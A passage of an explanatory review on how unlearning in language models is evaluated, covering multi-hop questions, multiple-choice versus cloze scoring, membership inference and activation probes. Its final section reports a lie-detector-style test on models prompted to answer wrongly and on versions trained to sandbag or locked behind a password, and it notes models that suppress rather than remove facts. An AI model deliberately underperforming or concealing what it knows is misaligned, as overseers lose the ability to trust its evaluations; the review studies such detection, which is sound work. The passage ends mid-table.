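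They asked the questions before unlearning and again after applying each of 12 methods.

| Links in the question | Correct before unlearning | Correct afterwards, average of 12 methods |
|---|---|---|
| One | 98.6% | 20.1% |
| Two | 97.2% | 27.0% |
| Three | 84.1% | 33.9% |

The longer questions were harder than the shorter ones before unlearning but easier after it, and all 12 methods showed the same rise from one link to three. Replacing a name in the middle of a two-link question with an alias, such as "Stephen Edwin King" for "Stephen King", raised the average by another 2.4 points. Prompting the model to solve the question step by step made almost no difference. Shah and colleagues suggest that unlearning disrupts the route a model normally takes to answer a direct question and leaves other routes open. But these facts concern real people, and without a reference model that was never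 trained on them, we can't tell how many of the answers a model could have guessed.

Qian and colleagues found a less regular pattern. They built questions from Wikidata facts and the Harry Potter books, and tested six unlearning methods on three models. Besides direct questions, they asked questions in six logical forms. A chain question might ask which continent Louis Joseph's country of citizenship is on, without naming France. An alias question uses another name for the same person or thing, and an elimination question rules out the alternatives. The table shows how much of its original accuracy Llama 3.1 8B Instruct lost with three of the methods.

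| Form of question | Gradient ascent | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 72.0% | 71.9% | 22.0% |
| Chain | 82.8% | 60.6% | 33.0% |
| Alias | 69.1% | 59.9% | 81.6% |
| Elimination | 33.3% | 31.4% | 81.3% |

On direct questions, it seems that RMU did little and the other two methods worked fairly well. Elimination questions reverse this ranking. Chain questions did not consistently expose more knowledge than direct ones. In 10 of the 18 combinations of model and method, the model lost less accuracy on chains than on direct questions, and in the other 8 it lost more. By contrast, the averages from Shah and colleagues amount to losses of 80, 72 and 60 per cent on the same scale for one, two and three links. Both teams tested the same Llama model, so the disagreement probably comes from the facts, the questions or the way they applied the methods.

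Some of these scores must also reflect something other than memory. One method made Llama 55 per cent more accurate on questions that apply a general rule to a particular case. Unlearning can't have taught it new facts, so it may have changed how readily the model answers such questions. Ruling out alternatives also makes guessing easier. Qian and colleagues also tried techniques for recovering removed answers, and got some back from most of the unlearned models.

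### Working out the answer from other facts

If a model answers the question about Jack Torrance, it has probably kept the link between *The Shining* and Stephen King, because the question depends on it. Otherwise, the model either guessed luckily or used a separate association between Torrance and King. Other questions let a model work out the forgotten fact from facts that nobody tried to remove. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has forgotten that Mount Fuji is a volcano. The model can still infer this if it knows that Mount Fuji has a crater at the summit and that volcanic activity forms craters.

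*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) calls unlearning superficial if it removes a fact that the model can still deduce from what it retains, and deep if it also prevents the deduction. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction measurable. It defines the strength of a chain of supporting facts as the model's confidence in the fact it is least sure of. Deep unlearning requires the model's confidence in the target fact, and the strength of every chain that leads to it, to fall below a set threshold. To make a model forget that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, for example, a developer would also have to weaken its knowledge that Arthur is Ron's father or that he is Ginny's, and likewise for their mother, Molly. Wang and colleagues choose the set of facts that breaks every known chain with the least damage, but the model still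 loses facts that were not the target.

Whether a deduced answer counts as a failure depends on the purpose of the unlearning. A model that had never read that Ron and Ginny were siblings, but had read who their parents were, could make the same deduction. If the goal is to match a model never trained on the fact, a correct answer reached this way is not evidence of residual knowledge. For someone who wants to keep a fact private, it makes little difference whether the model remembers the fact or deduces it. Shah and colleagues take the second view, arguing that users and regulators care whether the information is accessible, not how a question is phrased.

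Wei and colleagues test whether a target fact can still be deduced from what an unlearned model knows. They ask the model about related facts, with "yes", "no" and "unknown" as the options, and keep those it affirms with enough confidence. A stronger language model then judges whether the target fact follows from them. They conclude that the usual tests overestimate how well unlearning works. Their method shows what a capable reasoner could infer from the model's remaining knowledge, which matters if an attacker might do the same, but not whether the unlearned model would make the inference itself. The judge may also already know the target fact, which could make weak evidence look sufficient, although Wei and colleagues checked its verdicts against those of human experts.

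To find out whether a model remembers a fact or deduces it, a tester would need a reference model that had learned the same supporting facts but never the fact itself. This is feasible when the facts are invented, as in TOFU.

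## Why do multiple-choice and cloze tests disagree?

A multiple-choice question shows a model the right answer, along with wrong ones to compare it with. Suppose the question asks which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk, and the options are Oasis, Blur, Pulp and Radiohead. A model can pick Oasis without knowing this fact if it knows that the club was in Manchester and that Oasis is the only Manchester band of the four. The options may also contain clues that have nothing to do with music. For example, the right answer tends to be the longest, because question writers often take more care to make it precise.

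A cloze probe that scores each candidate separately does not let the model compare them, which makes the task harder. It also introduces a different error, because a candidate's probability depends on its wording as well as on the model's knowledge. A model may assign "Blur" a higher probability than "Oasis" in general, or may contain the answer but assign a higher probability to a different form of it. In a multiple-choice test the model outputs only a letter, so the wording matters less, but the model has to connect each letter with its option and may output one letter more often regardless of the question.

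### Scoring well without knowledge

Testers often correct multiple-choice scores for guessing. Suppose a model knows a share *k* of the answers and picks at random among four options for the rest. Its accuracy is then *p* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, and solving for *k* gives

*k* = (*p* − 0.25) / 0.75

An accuracy of 25 per cent corresponds to no knowledge, and 62.5 per cent to knowing half of the answers.

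The formula fails if a model can guess better than chance when it doesn't know the answer. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46 per cent on WMDP-Bio, the biology part of WMDP. From that score, the formula estimates that 28 per cent of the answers are known, although this method doesn't require reading the questions.

They also gave three language models the options without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B chose the correct answer 54.7 per cent of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.4 per cent and OLMo 2 32B 50.1 per cent. Llama 3.3 is unlikely to have memorised the benchmark, because its training data reportedly ends a few months before WMDP came out.

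Careless question writing is only part of the reason for these scores. Many of the options are full statements, so a model that knows the subject may be able to tell which one is true without seeing the question. If the options included "Oasis made their debut at the Boardwalk" and "Blur made their debut at the Boardwalk", a model that knew the fact could choose correctly from the options alone.

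The formula also treats knowledge as all or nothing, as does subtracting false alarms from hits in human recognition tests. A model that rules out two of the four options on every question and guesses between the other two will be right half the time. The formula then gives 33 per cent, although the model may be unable to identify the correct answer to any question without guessing.

### Two stricter versions of WMDP-Bio

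O'Brien and colleagues built two smaller tests to reduce these problems. For the first, they removed the 405 questions (32 per cent of the total) that all three models had answered correctly when shown only the answer options. Three models guessing independently would all have been right on about 20 questions. The remaining 868 questions make up the robust set.

The overall scores imply that the three models, still answering without seeing the questions, would get about 34, 29 and 27 per cent of the robust set right. These scores are much closer to chance, but the same three models were used to choose which questions to remove. Another model might find clues that they missed.

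The second test is a cloze probe. The researchers used OpenAI's o3 model to identify 197 questions that make sense only with the options in view, such as those with "both A and C" as an option, and dropped them. For each of the remaining 1,076 questions, they counted the answer with the highest length-corrected probability as the tested model's choice. Random guessing would again score 25 per cent.

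The table compares the researchers' unfiltered model with two filtered ones and two ordinary open models. The strict filter used only the keyword list. The milder filter also used only the keyword list for most of pretraining, but in a short final stage it kept documents that a classifier labeled harmless. "Shortcut questions" are the 405 questions that the researchers removed.

| Model | All questions | Shortcut questions | Robust set | Cloze set |
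|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Strict filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% | 24.4% |
| Milder filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% | 26.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 61.0% | 79.5% | 52.4% | 36.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4% | 89.1% | 64.6% | 46.3% |

Both filtered models are at chance on the cloze set, where the standard error of a guesser's score is about 1.3 points. On the robust set they are nine or ten points above chance, which is at least six standard errors. The two sets share at least 671 questions, but the cloze set can also include shortcut questions, and the robust set can also include questions that need their options. Part of the difference between the last two columns may therefore come from the questions rather than the format.

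O'Brien and colleagues also applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. Their chart shows that circuit breaking lowered the score on the robust set slightly further than filtering did, while filtering lowered the score on the cloze set slightly further. A developer who used only one test would therefore choose a different method depending on the test.

The filtered models can help settle which ranking to trust, because they are close to a never-trained reference. They score about 34 or 35 per cent on the robust set, so 25 per cent is too low a floor for that test. An unlearned model that scored 35 per cent would show no sign of residual knowledge, although the guessing formula would give an estimate of 13 per cent of answers known. A circuit-broken model that scores below the filtered ones may have lost some of its ability to use clues or general biology, rather than more of the target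 knowledge. Its slightly higher cloze score suggests that it may even have kept more of that knowledge, and further training restores its scores much faster than those of the filtered models.

The filtered models are an imperfect reference because a keyword list will miss some relevant documents. A small part of their above-chance score may come from knowledge the filter was meant to keep out.

### Test-taking strategies or general knowledge?

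O'Brien and colleagues found that manipulating the filtered models' activations raised multiple-choice scores but not cloze scores. They suspect that their models learned general strategies for answering multiple-choice questions. The filtered models also score 14 to 23 points higher on shortcut questions than on the robust set, which fits this explanation.

But strategies can't fully explain the scores on the shortcut questions. Choosing the longest option works equally well for a model that has read about the subject and one that hasn't, yet strict filtering reduced the score on shortcut questions by 24 points, compared with only 8.5 points on the robust set. Many shortcut questions therefore seem to test knowledge as well, presumably because a model that knows the subject can recognise the true statement. By removing them, the researchers probably discarded some good, easy questions along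 with the badly written ones.

Another possibility is that the filtered models did worse than the unfiltered one only because the filter had removed examples of multiple-choice questions. To check, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model and the one with the milder filter on a further 98,764 multiple-choice documents, which they had also filtered for biology. The unfiltered model's score on the robust set rose from 43.6 to 45.6 per cent, and the other's rose from 33.9 to 35.8 per cent. Practice helped both about equally, so a lack of it doesn't explain the difference between them. The check doesn't explain how the filtered model scored 33.9 per cent before the extra training.

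The filtered models may have ruled out wrong options using general biology, which the filter left largely intact. Showing them only the options from the robust set, without the questions, would help to separate the two explanations. If they still scored about 35 per cent, they would be relying on the options themselves. If they fell to 25 per cent, they would need the question, which would point to reasoning from general knowledge.

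Ordinary models also show a gap between multiple-choice and cloze tests, as they do between recall and recognition. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scores 18 points lower on the cloze set than on the robust set. The format can also change how ordinary models rank. Gemma 3 4B and the unfiltered model are level on the cloze set, but Gemma scores nine points higher on the robust set. Tulu 3 8B, another open chat model, is behind Llama on the robust set, with 61.4 per cent, but ahead of it on the cloze set, with 49.8 per cent.

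### Equal scores after unlearning

Two unlearned models can have the same multiple-choice score for different reasons. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, used 12 methods to remove WMDP's biology material from Llama 3 8B Instruct. The model chose the right option 28 per cent of the time after NPO and 27 per cent after RMU. Both scores are close to chance, so a tester who saw only these scores would call the methods equally effective.

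The researchers also had the models write out their answers and used an entailment model to grade them. The original model was right 70 per cent of the time, the RMU model 16 per cent and the NPO model 2 per cent. A larger entailment model and GPT-4o mini gave similar results, so the difference doesn't depend on the grader.

The NPO model's 2 per cent, which seems to put NPO ahead, partly reflects a damaged ability to write. In the example that Fan and colleagues print, the model answers by repeating a meaningless string. They also looked at the logits, the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them to probabilities. NPO had pushed the logits for A, B, C and D down to similarly low values, well below those for tokens that led to malformed text. RMU had left the logits closer to their original values but changed how the options ranked. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice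 exam, the RMU model scored 60 per cent and the NPO model 46 per cent.

RMU raises the opposite concern, because a method that only reorders the options can make a multiple-choice test understate what a model knows. The RMU model knows about 3 per cent of the answers according to the guessing formula, yet it wrote the right answer 16 per cent of the time. This is good evidence of residual knowledge only if the model saw the questions without the options. In the printed example, the original model's written answer begins with "B.", which suggests that the options were still in the prompt. If they were, a model could get 25 per cent right by copying out an option at random, so a score of 16 per cent would not show residual knowledge.

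### One claim in four formats

*Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan, August 2026) compared formats more directly by asking about the same facts in several ways. Its 170 claims came from 76 computer-science papers in the training data of OLMo 3 7B, an open model. One claim was that training a multilingual system on English job titles makes it better at ranking job skills in English and worse in other languages.

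Each claim had two questions in each of four formats, and the model's own answers were used to screen the questions. One format offered four options, and another asked whether a statement was true or false. The fill-in-the-blank questions printed two possible answers beside the gap, so they tested recognition rather than recall. Assertion–reason questions gave two statements and asked whether each was true and whether the second explained the first.

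The researchers divided the questions into two sets covering the same claims. They made the model unlearn the first set with gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on material the model should retain. Before unlearning, the model got 6 per cent of the first set wrong and 11 per cent of the second. The table shows its errors afterwards.

| Format | Errors expected from guessing | Errors on the unlearned set | Errors on the other set |
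|---|---|---|---|
| Four options | 75% | 15.2% | 6.5% |
| Fill in the blank, two options | 50% | 38.6% | 17.3% |
| True or false | 50% | 67.3% | 0% |
| Assertion–reason | – | 50.6% | 17.6% |

Correcting for guessing widens the gap between the two tests. After correction, the model scores 80 per cent on four-option questions about the unlearned set and 23 per cent on fill-in-the-blank questions. Its corrected score on true-or-false questions is −35 per cent.

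Paul and colleagues interpret the high error rate on one set of true-or-false questions as stronger forgetting, but the 0 per cent error rate on the other set suggests that the model may instead have learned to answer "false" more often. In the example they print, the first statement about a claim is true and the second is false. If they divided the sets this way throughout, unlearning the first set meant training the model not to answer "true". A model trained this way could do badly on the first set and perfectly on the second without forgetting any of the claims.

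The reverse experiment fits this reading. When the researchers unlearned the second set instead, the model got 49.5 per cent of its true-or-false questions wrong but only 1 per cent of those in the first set. Treating "true" as the response of interest, as in a recognition test, gives these figures:

| Set unlearned | True statements called true | False statements called true | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
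| First | 33% | 0% | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Second | 99% | 50% | 2.2 | −1.1 |

The last two columns include a small standard adjustment, because *z* is infinite for a rate of 0. The model told true statements from false ones about equally well in both experiments, but its criterion for answering "true" became very strict in one and lax in the other. This analysis depends on a guess about how the sets were divided, but it shows how unlearning could produce a large drop in accuracy by changing only the model's tendency to give a certain answer.

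To check whether the model preferred particular letters, Paul and colleagues took ten of the four-option questions and presented each with its options in all 24 orders. Accuracy was 94.6 per cent before unlearning and 47.5 per cent afterwards, and it fell whichever position the right answer was in. A new preference for one letter therefore doesn't explain the loss. After unlearning, the model did much worse on these ten questions than on the full set of four-option questions, where it still got 85 per cent right. Trying more orders may have exposed choices that were already unstable, or the ten questions may have been unusual.

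### Saying yes to everything

A shifted criterion can also hide knowledge that a multiple-choice test would reveal. In *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025) tried to remove knowledge of ten people with Wikipedia articles from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, two people at a time. One of their methods, WHP+, trains the model on passages about other people, with their names replaced by the target's. They call this obfuscation because it adds false associations and may leave the true one in place.

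On open questions, WHP+ reduced the overlap between the model's answers and the right ones from 53 to 21 out of 100. The model usually gave a confident wrong answer, such as that Benedetto Varchi, a sixteenth-century Florentine historian, was born in New York. But when given five options, it still chose the right one 36.7 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

Sun and colleagues also turned each possible answer into a yes-or-no question, such as whether the historian Wilhelm Wattenbach was born in Rantzau. They compared WHP+ with their own method, DF-MCQ, which trains the model to assign equal probability to every option in a multiple-choice question about the target. The wrong answers in the third column did not appear in the WHP+ training passages.

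| Model | Says yes to right answers | Says yes to wrong answers | Correct with five options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 48% | 74.3% |
| WHP+ | 100% | 100% | 36.7% |
| DF-MCQ | 78% | 66% | 18.9% |

After WHP+, the model said yes to every question about the targets, so these answers contain no evidence of knowledge. The five-option test could still detect knowledge because, as in forced-choice tests of people, the model had to choose one option over the others.

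DF-MCQ's multiple-choice and open-question results are weak evidence that it removes knowledge much more thoroughly. Its model scores at chance with five options, but the method trains the model to give every option equal probability, so this score shows little more than that the training worked. The model also declines to answer 93 per cent of open questions, but the researchers adjusted the learning rate until it refused to write about the target. Yes-or-no questions were not part of the training. On these, the model was still somewhat more likely to answer yes to right answers than to wrong ones, although with only 23 right answers tested, the 12-point difference could be chance.

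DF-MCQ training also affected questions it was supposed to leave alone. On multiple-choice questions about other subjects in the same Wikipedia articles, accuracy fell from 76.7 to 63.2 per cent, compared with 73.1 per cent after WHP+. At least part of DF-MCQ's effect is therefore to disturb how the model chooses between options.

A single average can be unreliable because results vary widely between pairs of people. After WHP+, accuracy with five options ranged from 18.2 per cent for one pair to 71.8 per cent for another, where it had been 48.7 per cent before unlearning. WHP+ can't have taught the model true facts about these people, so the rise must come from a change in how it responds to the options. Accuracy also depends on which wrong options are used. Each question included one false answer from the WHP+ training passages, and the average probability the model gave that option rose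 from 3 per cent before unlearning to 29 per cent after.

Reordering the options can show whether a model has forgotten an answer or only a particular arrangement of the question. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (Khan, Laga and Sohel, 2026) applied this test to models that answer questions about images. After the options were reordered, unlearned models correctly answered 25 per cent of apparently forgotten science questions, compared with 6 per cent for a reference model trained only on the retain set. Some of these answers were probably still in the models. But with four options, a model whose choices had become random would also get an average of 25 per cent of its failed questions right on a second attempt.

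### Scores below chance

If a model scores further below random guessing than luck can explain, its choices must depend in some way on where the right answer is. The 18.9 per cent for DF-MCQ and the 24.4 per cent for the strict filter are both within one standard error of chance, so luck alone could explain them. But with 100 four-option questions, guessing gives 16 or fewer right answers only about 2 per cent of the time, so a score that low needs another explanation.

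Suppose an unlearned model chooses Blur, Pulp and Radiohead about equally often, regardless of the order of the options, and almost never chooses Oasis. The model must still distinguish Oasis from the other three. The obvious explanation is that it kept the fact and learned to avoid stating it. If so, a score near zero is evidence that the fact was suppressed rather than removed.

The information might also come from the unlearning itself. Gradient ascent and NPO train on the answers that the model is supposed to stop giving, so a model could learn from the forget set that "Oasis" is the wrong thing to say here. Paul and colleagues report a possible case, in which they used NPO, along with training on material to keep, to remove claims in retracted papers from Llama 3 8B. On the questions used for unlearning, exact matches with the right answer fell from 76 to 1.8 per cent, far below what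 guessing would give on a mixture of multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. On another set of questions about the same claims, the model still got 44 per cent right. Because the avoidance was so much stronger on the questions used in training, the model seems to have learned it during unlearning.

A model can also score low without knowing the right answer. A model that writes gibberish, or answers in the wrong form, gets every question wrong. A model that always says yes scores zero if the right answer is always no, as happened with WHP+. Wrong options that repeat what the model learned during unlearning will draw it away from the right one. Even on the robust version of WMDP-Bio, a model that relied on a shortcut might do worse than one that guessed, because removing the questions on which the shortcut works leaves a larger share on which it fails.

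When a reference model that never trained on the forget set is available, its score is a better baseline than chance. In the five main settings that Khan and colleagues tested, the reference models answered 77 to 82 per cent of the forget-set questions correctly, because they could work out most of the answers without having seen the questions. Of the 234 unlearned models, 64 had also lost much of their accuracy on the retain set, and these averaged between 30 and 42 per cent on the forget set. They scored about 40 points below the reference models, although a comparison with random guessing would suggest that they had kept some of the forgotten material.

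## Can likelihoods and internal states show knowledge that answers do not?

An unlearned model that answers "Blur" to the Boardwalk question, and picks Blur from four options, may still hold some trace of the Oasis fact. Testers with more access than an ordinary user can look for it in the probabilities the model assigns to a text about the club, or in the activations it computes while processing such a text. What they find is not always knowledge of the fact.

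### Membership inference

Membership inference tries to determine whether a text was in a model's training data. The simplest method uses the loss, which is the average of −log *p* over the text's tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gave each token. Training lowers the loss on the texts it uses, so a low loss suggests that a text was among them. This works like an old/new recognition test, with training texts (called members) as the old items and comparable unseen texts as the new ones. Like familiarity, the loss is a matter of degree and contains no details of where the text was encountered.

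A cliché has a low loss whether or not the model was trained on it. Min-K, a common refinement, therefore averages the log-probabilities of only the least probable tokens, usually the bottom 20 per cent. An unseen text is more likely than a memorised one to contain a few words to which the model assigns a low probability.

Researchers usually report the AUC and the hit rate at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. To find the hit rate, they set the cut-off so that only 1 per cent of unseen texts pass as members, then measure the share of real members that pass. Guessing gives a hit rate of 1 per cent. The two measures can conflict, as in these results for the open model Pythia 2.8B from *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2024). The blind test uses only the texts, not the model.

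| Source of the texts | AUC, loss | Hit rate at 1% false alarms, loss | AUC, blind | Hit rate at 1% false alarms, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer code from GitHub | 0.81 | 37.2% | 0.79 | 0% |
| Mathematics | 0.68 | 1.1% | 0.67 | 0% |
| Scientific preprints | 0.57 | 2.7% | 0.50 | 1.0% |
| Hacker News | 0.53 | 2.0% | 0.50 | 0.5% |

The AUC of 0.68 on mathematics is weak evidence of memorisation. The blind test does almost as well, so the members must differ from the other texts in ways unrelated to the model's memory. The AUC for code has the same weakness. At the strict cut-off, however, the loss picks out 37.2 per cent of the code that Pythia trained on and the blind test picks out none, which is good evidence that the model memorised some of it.

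Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, found that membership inference attacks barely beat guessing in most settings. They attribute this to training on huge datasets with few passes over each text, and to the blurred boundary between seen and unseen text. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, used a stronger attack, training many reference models for comparison, on models of up to a billion parameters. It worked, but its AUC was below 0.7 in practical settings.

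Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that membership inference works on language models only when the tester can pool several documents from the same source. In a rough calculation that assumes the losses of members and unseen texts follow normal curves of equal spread, an AUC of 0.55 on single texts corresponds to a *d*′ of about 0.18. Averaging over 100 independent texts would make *d*′ ten times larger and raise the AUC to about 0.90. A publisher with thousands of articles might therefore get a clear result that a person with one web page could not.

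### Low scores after unlearning

A test that detects few training texts before unlearning can provide little evidence that unlearning worked. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *When Machine Unlearning Meets Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, used Min-K at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. It identified only 4.1 per cent of the texts to be forgotten on the unmodified model. After four unlearning methods were applied to samples from Llama 2 7B's training data, the hit rate was between 1.2 and 2.2 per cent. The unseen texts used for comparison were news articles from 2025, which differ from the forget set in date and style, so the test may partly have measured those differences.

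The paper's own method, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged, has the lowest score, 1.2 per cent. It looks up the forbidden subject in an outside database and adds an instruction to the prompt to keep that subject confidential. The model retains everything it learned, yet it scores almost the same as a model never trained on the texts.

Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, object more generally to treating a failed membership test as proof of forgetting. A membership test learns to separate members from unseen texts, but an unlearned text is neither. Training lowered its loss, and then unlearning raised it, perhaps well above the loss of texts the model never saw. Any cut-off would put such a text on the "unseen" side, even though its loss is unlike that of an unseen text. Sun, Wei and colleagues prove an upper limit on the test's error that grows with this mismatch. This limit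 doesn't show how large the error is in practice, but it means that good results on ordinary texts don't guarantee good results on unlearned ones.

Their alternative treats the unlearned texts as a mixture, in which a share ρ resembles unseen texts and the rest resemble members, and estimates ρ without training reference models. This answers their own objection poorly, because such a mixture would contain no texts with higher loss than both groups.

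### Traces of the unlearning itself

Cohen, Nemcovesky and Mendelson (2025), in *REMIND*, make about 15 variants of a text by replacing some of its tokens with others close in meaning, and measure how the model's loss changes from one variant to the next. The loss tends to be flat around unlearned texts and to vary more around retained and unseen ones. A classifier trained on labelled examples uses 14 measurements of this variation to sort texts into retained, forgotten and unseen.

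On average across several models and benchmarks, REMIND distinguished forgotten texts from the rest with an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.64 for the best older test. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, it found 28.6 per cent of the forgotten texts, compared with 8.7 per cent for the best older test. When Cohen and colleagues reworded the texts, REMIND's scores fell to 0.72 and 16.6 per cent.

The results behind these averages vary widely. For one unlearning method on WMDP, the AUC was at least 0.98. After a variant of NPO had removed ten TOFU authors from Llama 2 7B, it was 0.58 with one classifier and 0.54 with another, and on the Harry Potter books in MUSE it was 0.59 and 0.57. The WMDP comparison, which gave the best results, was also the least controlled. WMDP has no set of unseen texts, so Cohen and colleagues used its test set instead, and the classifier may have recognised those items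 by their form. Running REMIND on the original model, before any unlearning, would show how much of its success depends on such differences in form.

Flat loss around a text is a trace of the unlearning and could appear even if the model had completely lost the text's facts, although Cohen and colleagues interpret it as residual memorisation. It does show that the model differs from a reference model never trained on the forgotten texts, for which they would be ordinary unseen texts.

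Unlearning can reveal which material it was meant to remove. In *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025) made Llama 2 7B unlearn a single question and its answer, then tried to pick out that question from five candidates, where guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time. Over 101 such models, choosing the question with the highest loss succeeded 19.8 per cent of the time and a more elaborate loss test 22.7 per cent, both within one standard error of guessing. With access to the model's parameters, they found the right question 99 per cent of the time.

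That last test benefited from the unlearning method, which trained a small set of added parameters and left the rest unchanged. A simpler test based on the parameters succeeded 40.5 per cent of the time. Even the best test finds only the question and does not show whether the model still has the answer.

Other evidence suggests that outsiders may not always need the parameters to detect unlearning. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, report detectable traces in models' behaviour as well as in their internal states. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) mentions stock refusals and abnormally high loss as signs of unlearning. It also describes a conflict for developers, because a change large enough to prove that they deleted something also reveals what it was. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025)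 reports that comparing the models from before and after unlearning identifies forget-set members better than ordinary membership tests on the original model.

These traces are much harder to find in the model's response to a single question. Berta and Cerquitelli (2026), in *Eraserhead at SVELA*, trained classifiers on statistics of the model's output scores to sort facts about invented people into retained, forgotten and never learned. The classifiers' macro-F1, which gives the three classes equal weight, was at most 0.33 for whole people and 0.29 for single facts. Random guessing among three equally common classes would get about 0.33.

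### Seeing a text and knowing a fact

Membership inference tests whether a model was trained on a particular text, not whether it knows the facts in that text. Suppose a developer removes a magazine article that mentions Oasis's first gig, but the model may also have learned about the gig from a fan page that the developer did not remove. A perfect membership test would correctly show that the article's influence was gone, while the model could still name the band. Conversely, a model may assign a slightly higher probability to an article it saw once but be unable to answer any question about it, much as Orhan's model still assigned higher probability to its old word sequences when it could no longer recall them.

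Membership in the training data also differs from knowledge because it depends on wording. Duan and colleagues found that small changes to a text have a large effect on membership tests. A paraphrase of the magazine article counts as unseen, even though it states the same fact about the same club. Membership is the right measure for a person who wants a particular document's influence removed, but a poor one for a developer who wants a model not to know something.

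Likelihoods can test the fact instead if the tester compares the true sentence with an otherwise identical one that names Blur, repeats the comparison in several wordings, and checks how strongly the reference model also prefers the true sentence. This is a type of cloze probe and shares the weaknesses of other cloze probes. In particular, it uses only the model's final output probabilities, which may not reflect everything that the earlier layers contain.

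### Linear probes

A linear probe looks at those earlier layers. Let **x** be the activations at one layer, typically a few thousand numbers, after the model has processed a question and a proposed answer. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into an estimated probability that the answer is right:

*P*(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(**w** · **x** + *b*))

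Researchers choose the weights **w** and the constant *b* to fit a set of questions with known answers, then test the probe on other questions. They keep the probe simple because a more powerful classifier could compute more of the answer itself instead of detecting it in the model's internal states.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used such a probe to test whether ordinary models hold facts that they don't express. They gave three open models about 1,700 questions on people's spouses, product makers, musicians' record labels and book authors. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers, had a language model mark them as right or wrong, and added the right answer if it had not come up.

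They measure knowledge by ranking answers. For each question, *K* is the share of pairs of a right and a wrong answer in which the right one gets the higher score. This is close to an AUC for a single question. The scores can come from the model's outputs or from the probe. In one example, they asked Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that has the same number as a BMW engine.

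| Answer | Right or wrong | Probability of generating it | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Right | about 0 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Right | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | Wrong | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | Wrong | about 0 | 0.028 |
| BMW | Wrong | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | Wrong | about 0 | 0.002 |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The generation probabilities rank three of them correctly, so *K* is 0.375. The probe ranks all eight correctly, so *K* is 1, although the model never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 samples. Gekhman and colleagues also asked the model whether each answer was true and used the probability of "True" as a score, which gave a *K* of 0.625. The evidence from the probe is in how it ranks the answers, since its highest score is below 0.5 and it would have rejected every answer as a yes-or-no test.

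The probe gave a higher average *K* than any of the output scores for all three models and all four kinds of question. On average, its *K* was 40 per cent higher than that of the best output score, ranging from 14 per cent higher for Llama 3 8B to 57 per cent for Gemma. In 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Repeated sampling can therefore miss a fact that a probe can tell apart from the alternatives using the model's activations.

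Nobody had tried to remove knowledge from these models, so here too a tester has to compare the gap before unlearning with the gap after it.

The probe also often fails to pick out a right answer when the samples include one. The samples included a right answer for 44.3 per cent of questions, but the answer with the highest probe score was right for only 23.7 per cent. Some of the difference must come from lucky guesses, which reflect no knowledge that a probe could find.

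### The Concealed Information Test

Police have a similar problem with suspects who deny knowing about a crime. In the Concealed Information Test, which the psychologist David Lykken described in 1959, an examiner looks for signs of recognition instead of a confession. Suppose that only the thief and the owner know that a stolen umbrella was green. The examiner names five colours, one at a time, and measures the suspect's physical response to each, such as a change in how well the skin conducts electricity. The thief should respond most strongly to green. An innocent person would do so only by chance, one time in five. With three such details, an innocent person's chance of responding most strongly to the true one every time is 1 in 125.

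The test uses only the difference between a suspect's response to green and their responses to the wrong colours, so it doesn't matter if a nervous suspect responds strongly to everything. But it detects knowledge, not guilt, so an innocent person who had read about the green umbrella in a newspaper might also fail.

Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, applied the same idea to activations. The model sees a question with its answer options, and the test reads the activations at the last token of each option. On questions that the model is known to answer correctly, Dingeto calculated the average difference between the right option and the wrong ones:

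**w** = average of (**x** for the right option − mean **x** for the wrong options)

For a new question, each option's score is **w** · **x**, and the highest-scoring option counts as the one the model recognises. Anything that affects all the options equally, such as the question's subject, adds the same amount to every score and leaves their order unchanged.

Dingeto counted a question as known only if the model, when it had no reason to hide anything, chose the right answer in every rotation of the options. The remaining questions provide a baseline. Chance is 0.25 with four options, but the baseline was often higher (0.28 to 0.40 in the main comparison), perhaps because models know something about many questions they don't answer reliably.

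When a prompt told eight models to give wrong answers, the test still identified the right option 70 to 87 per cent of the time. Dingeto also tried it on a circuit-broken version of Gemma 2 9B and on versions trained to sandbag, or deliberately underperform on a test. A password-locked model performs well only if the prompt contains a certain password.

| Version of Gemma 2 9B | Recognition of known answers | Unknown questions |
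|---|---|---|
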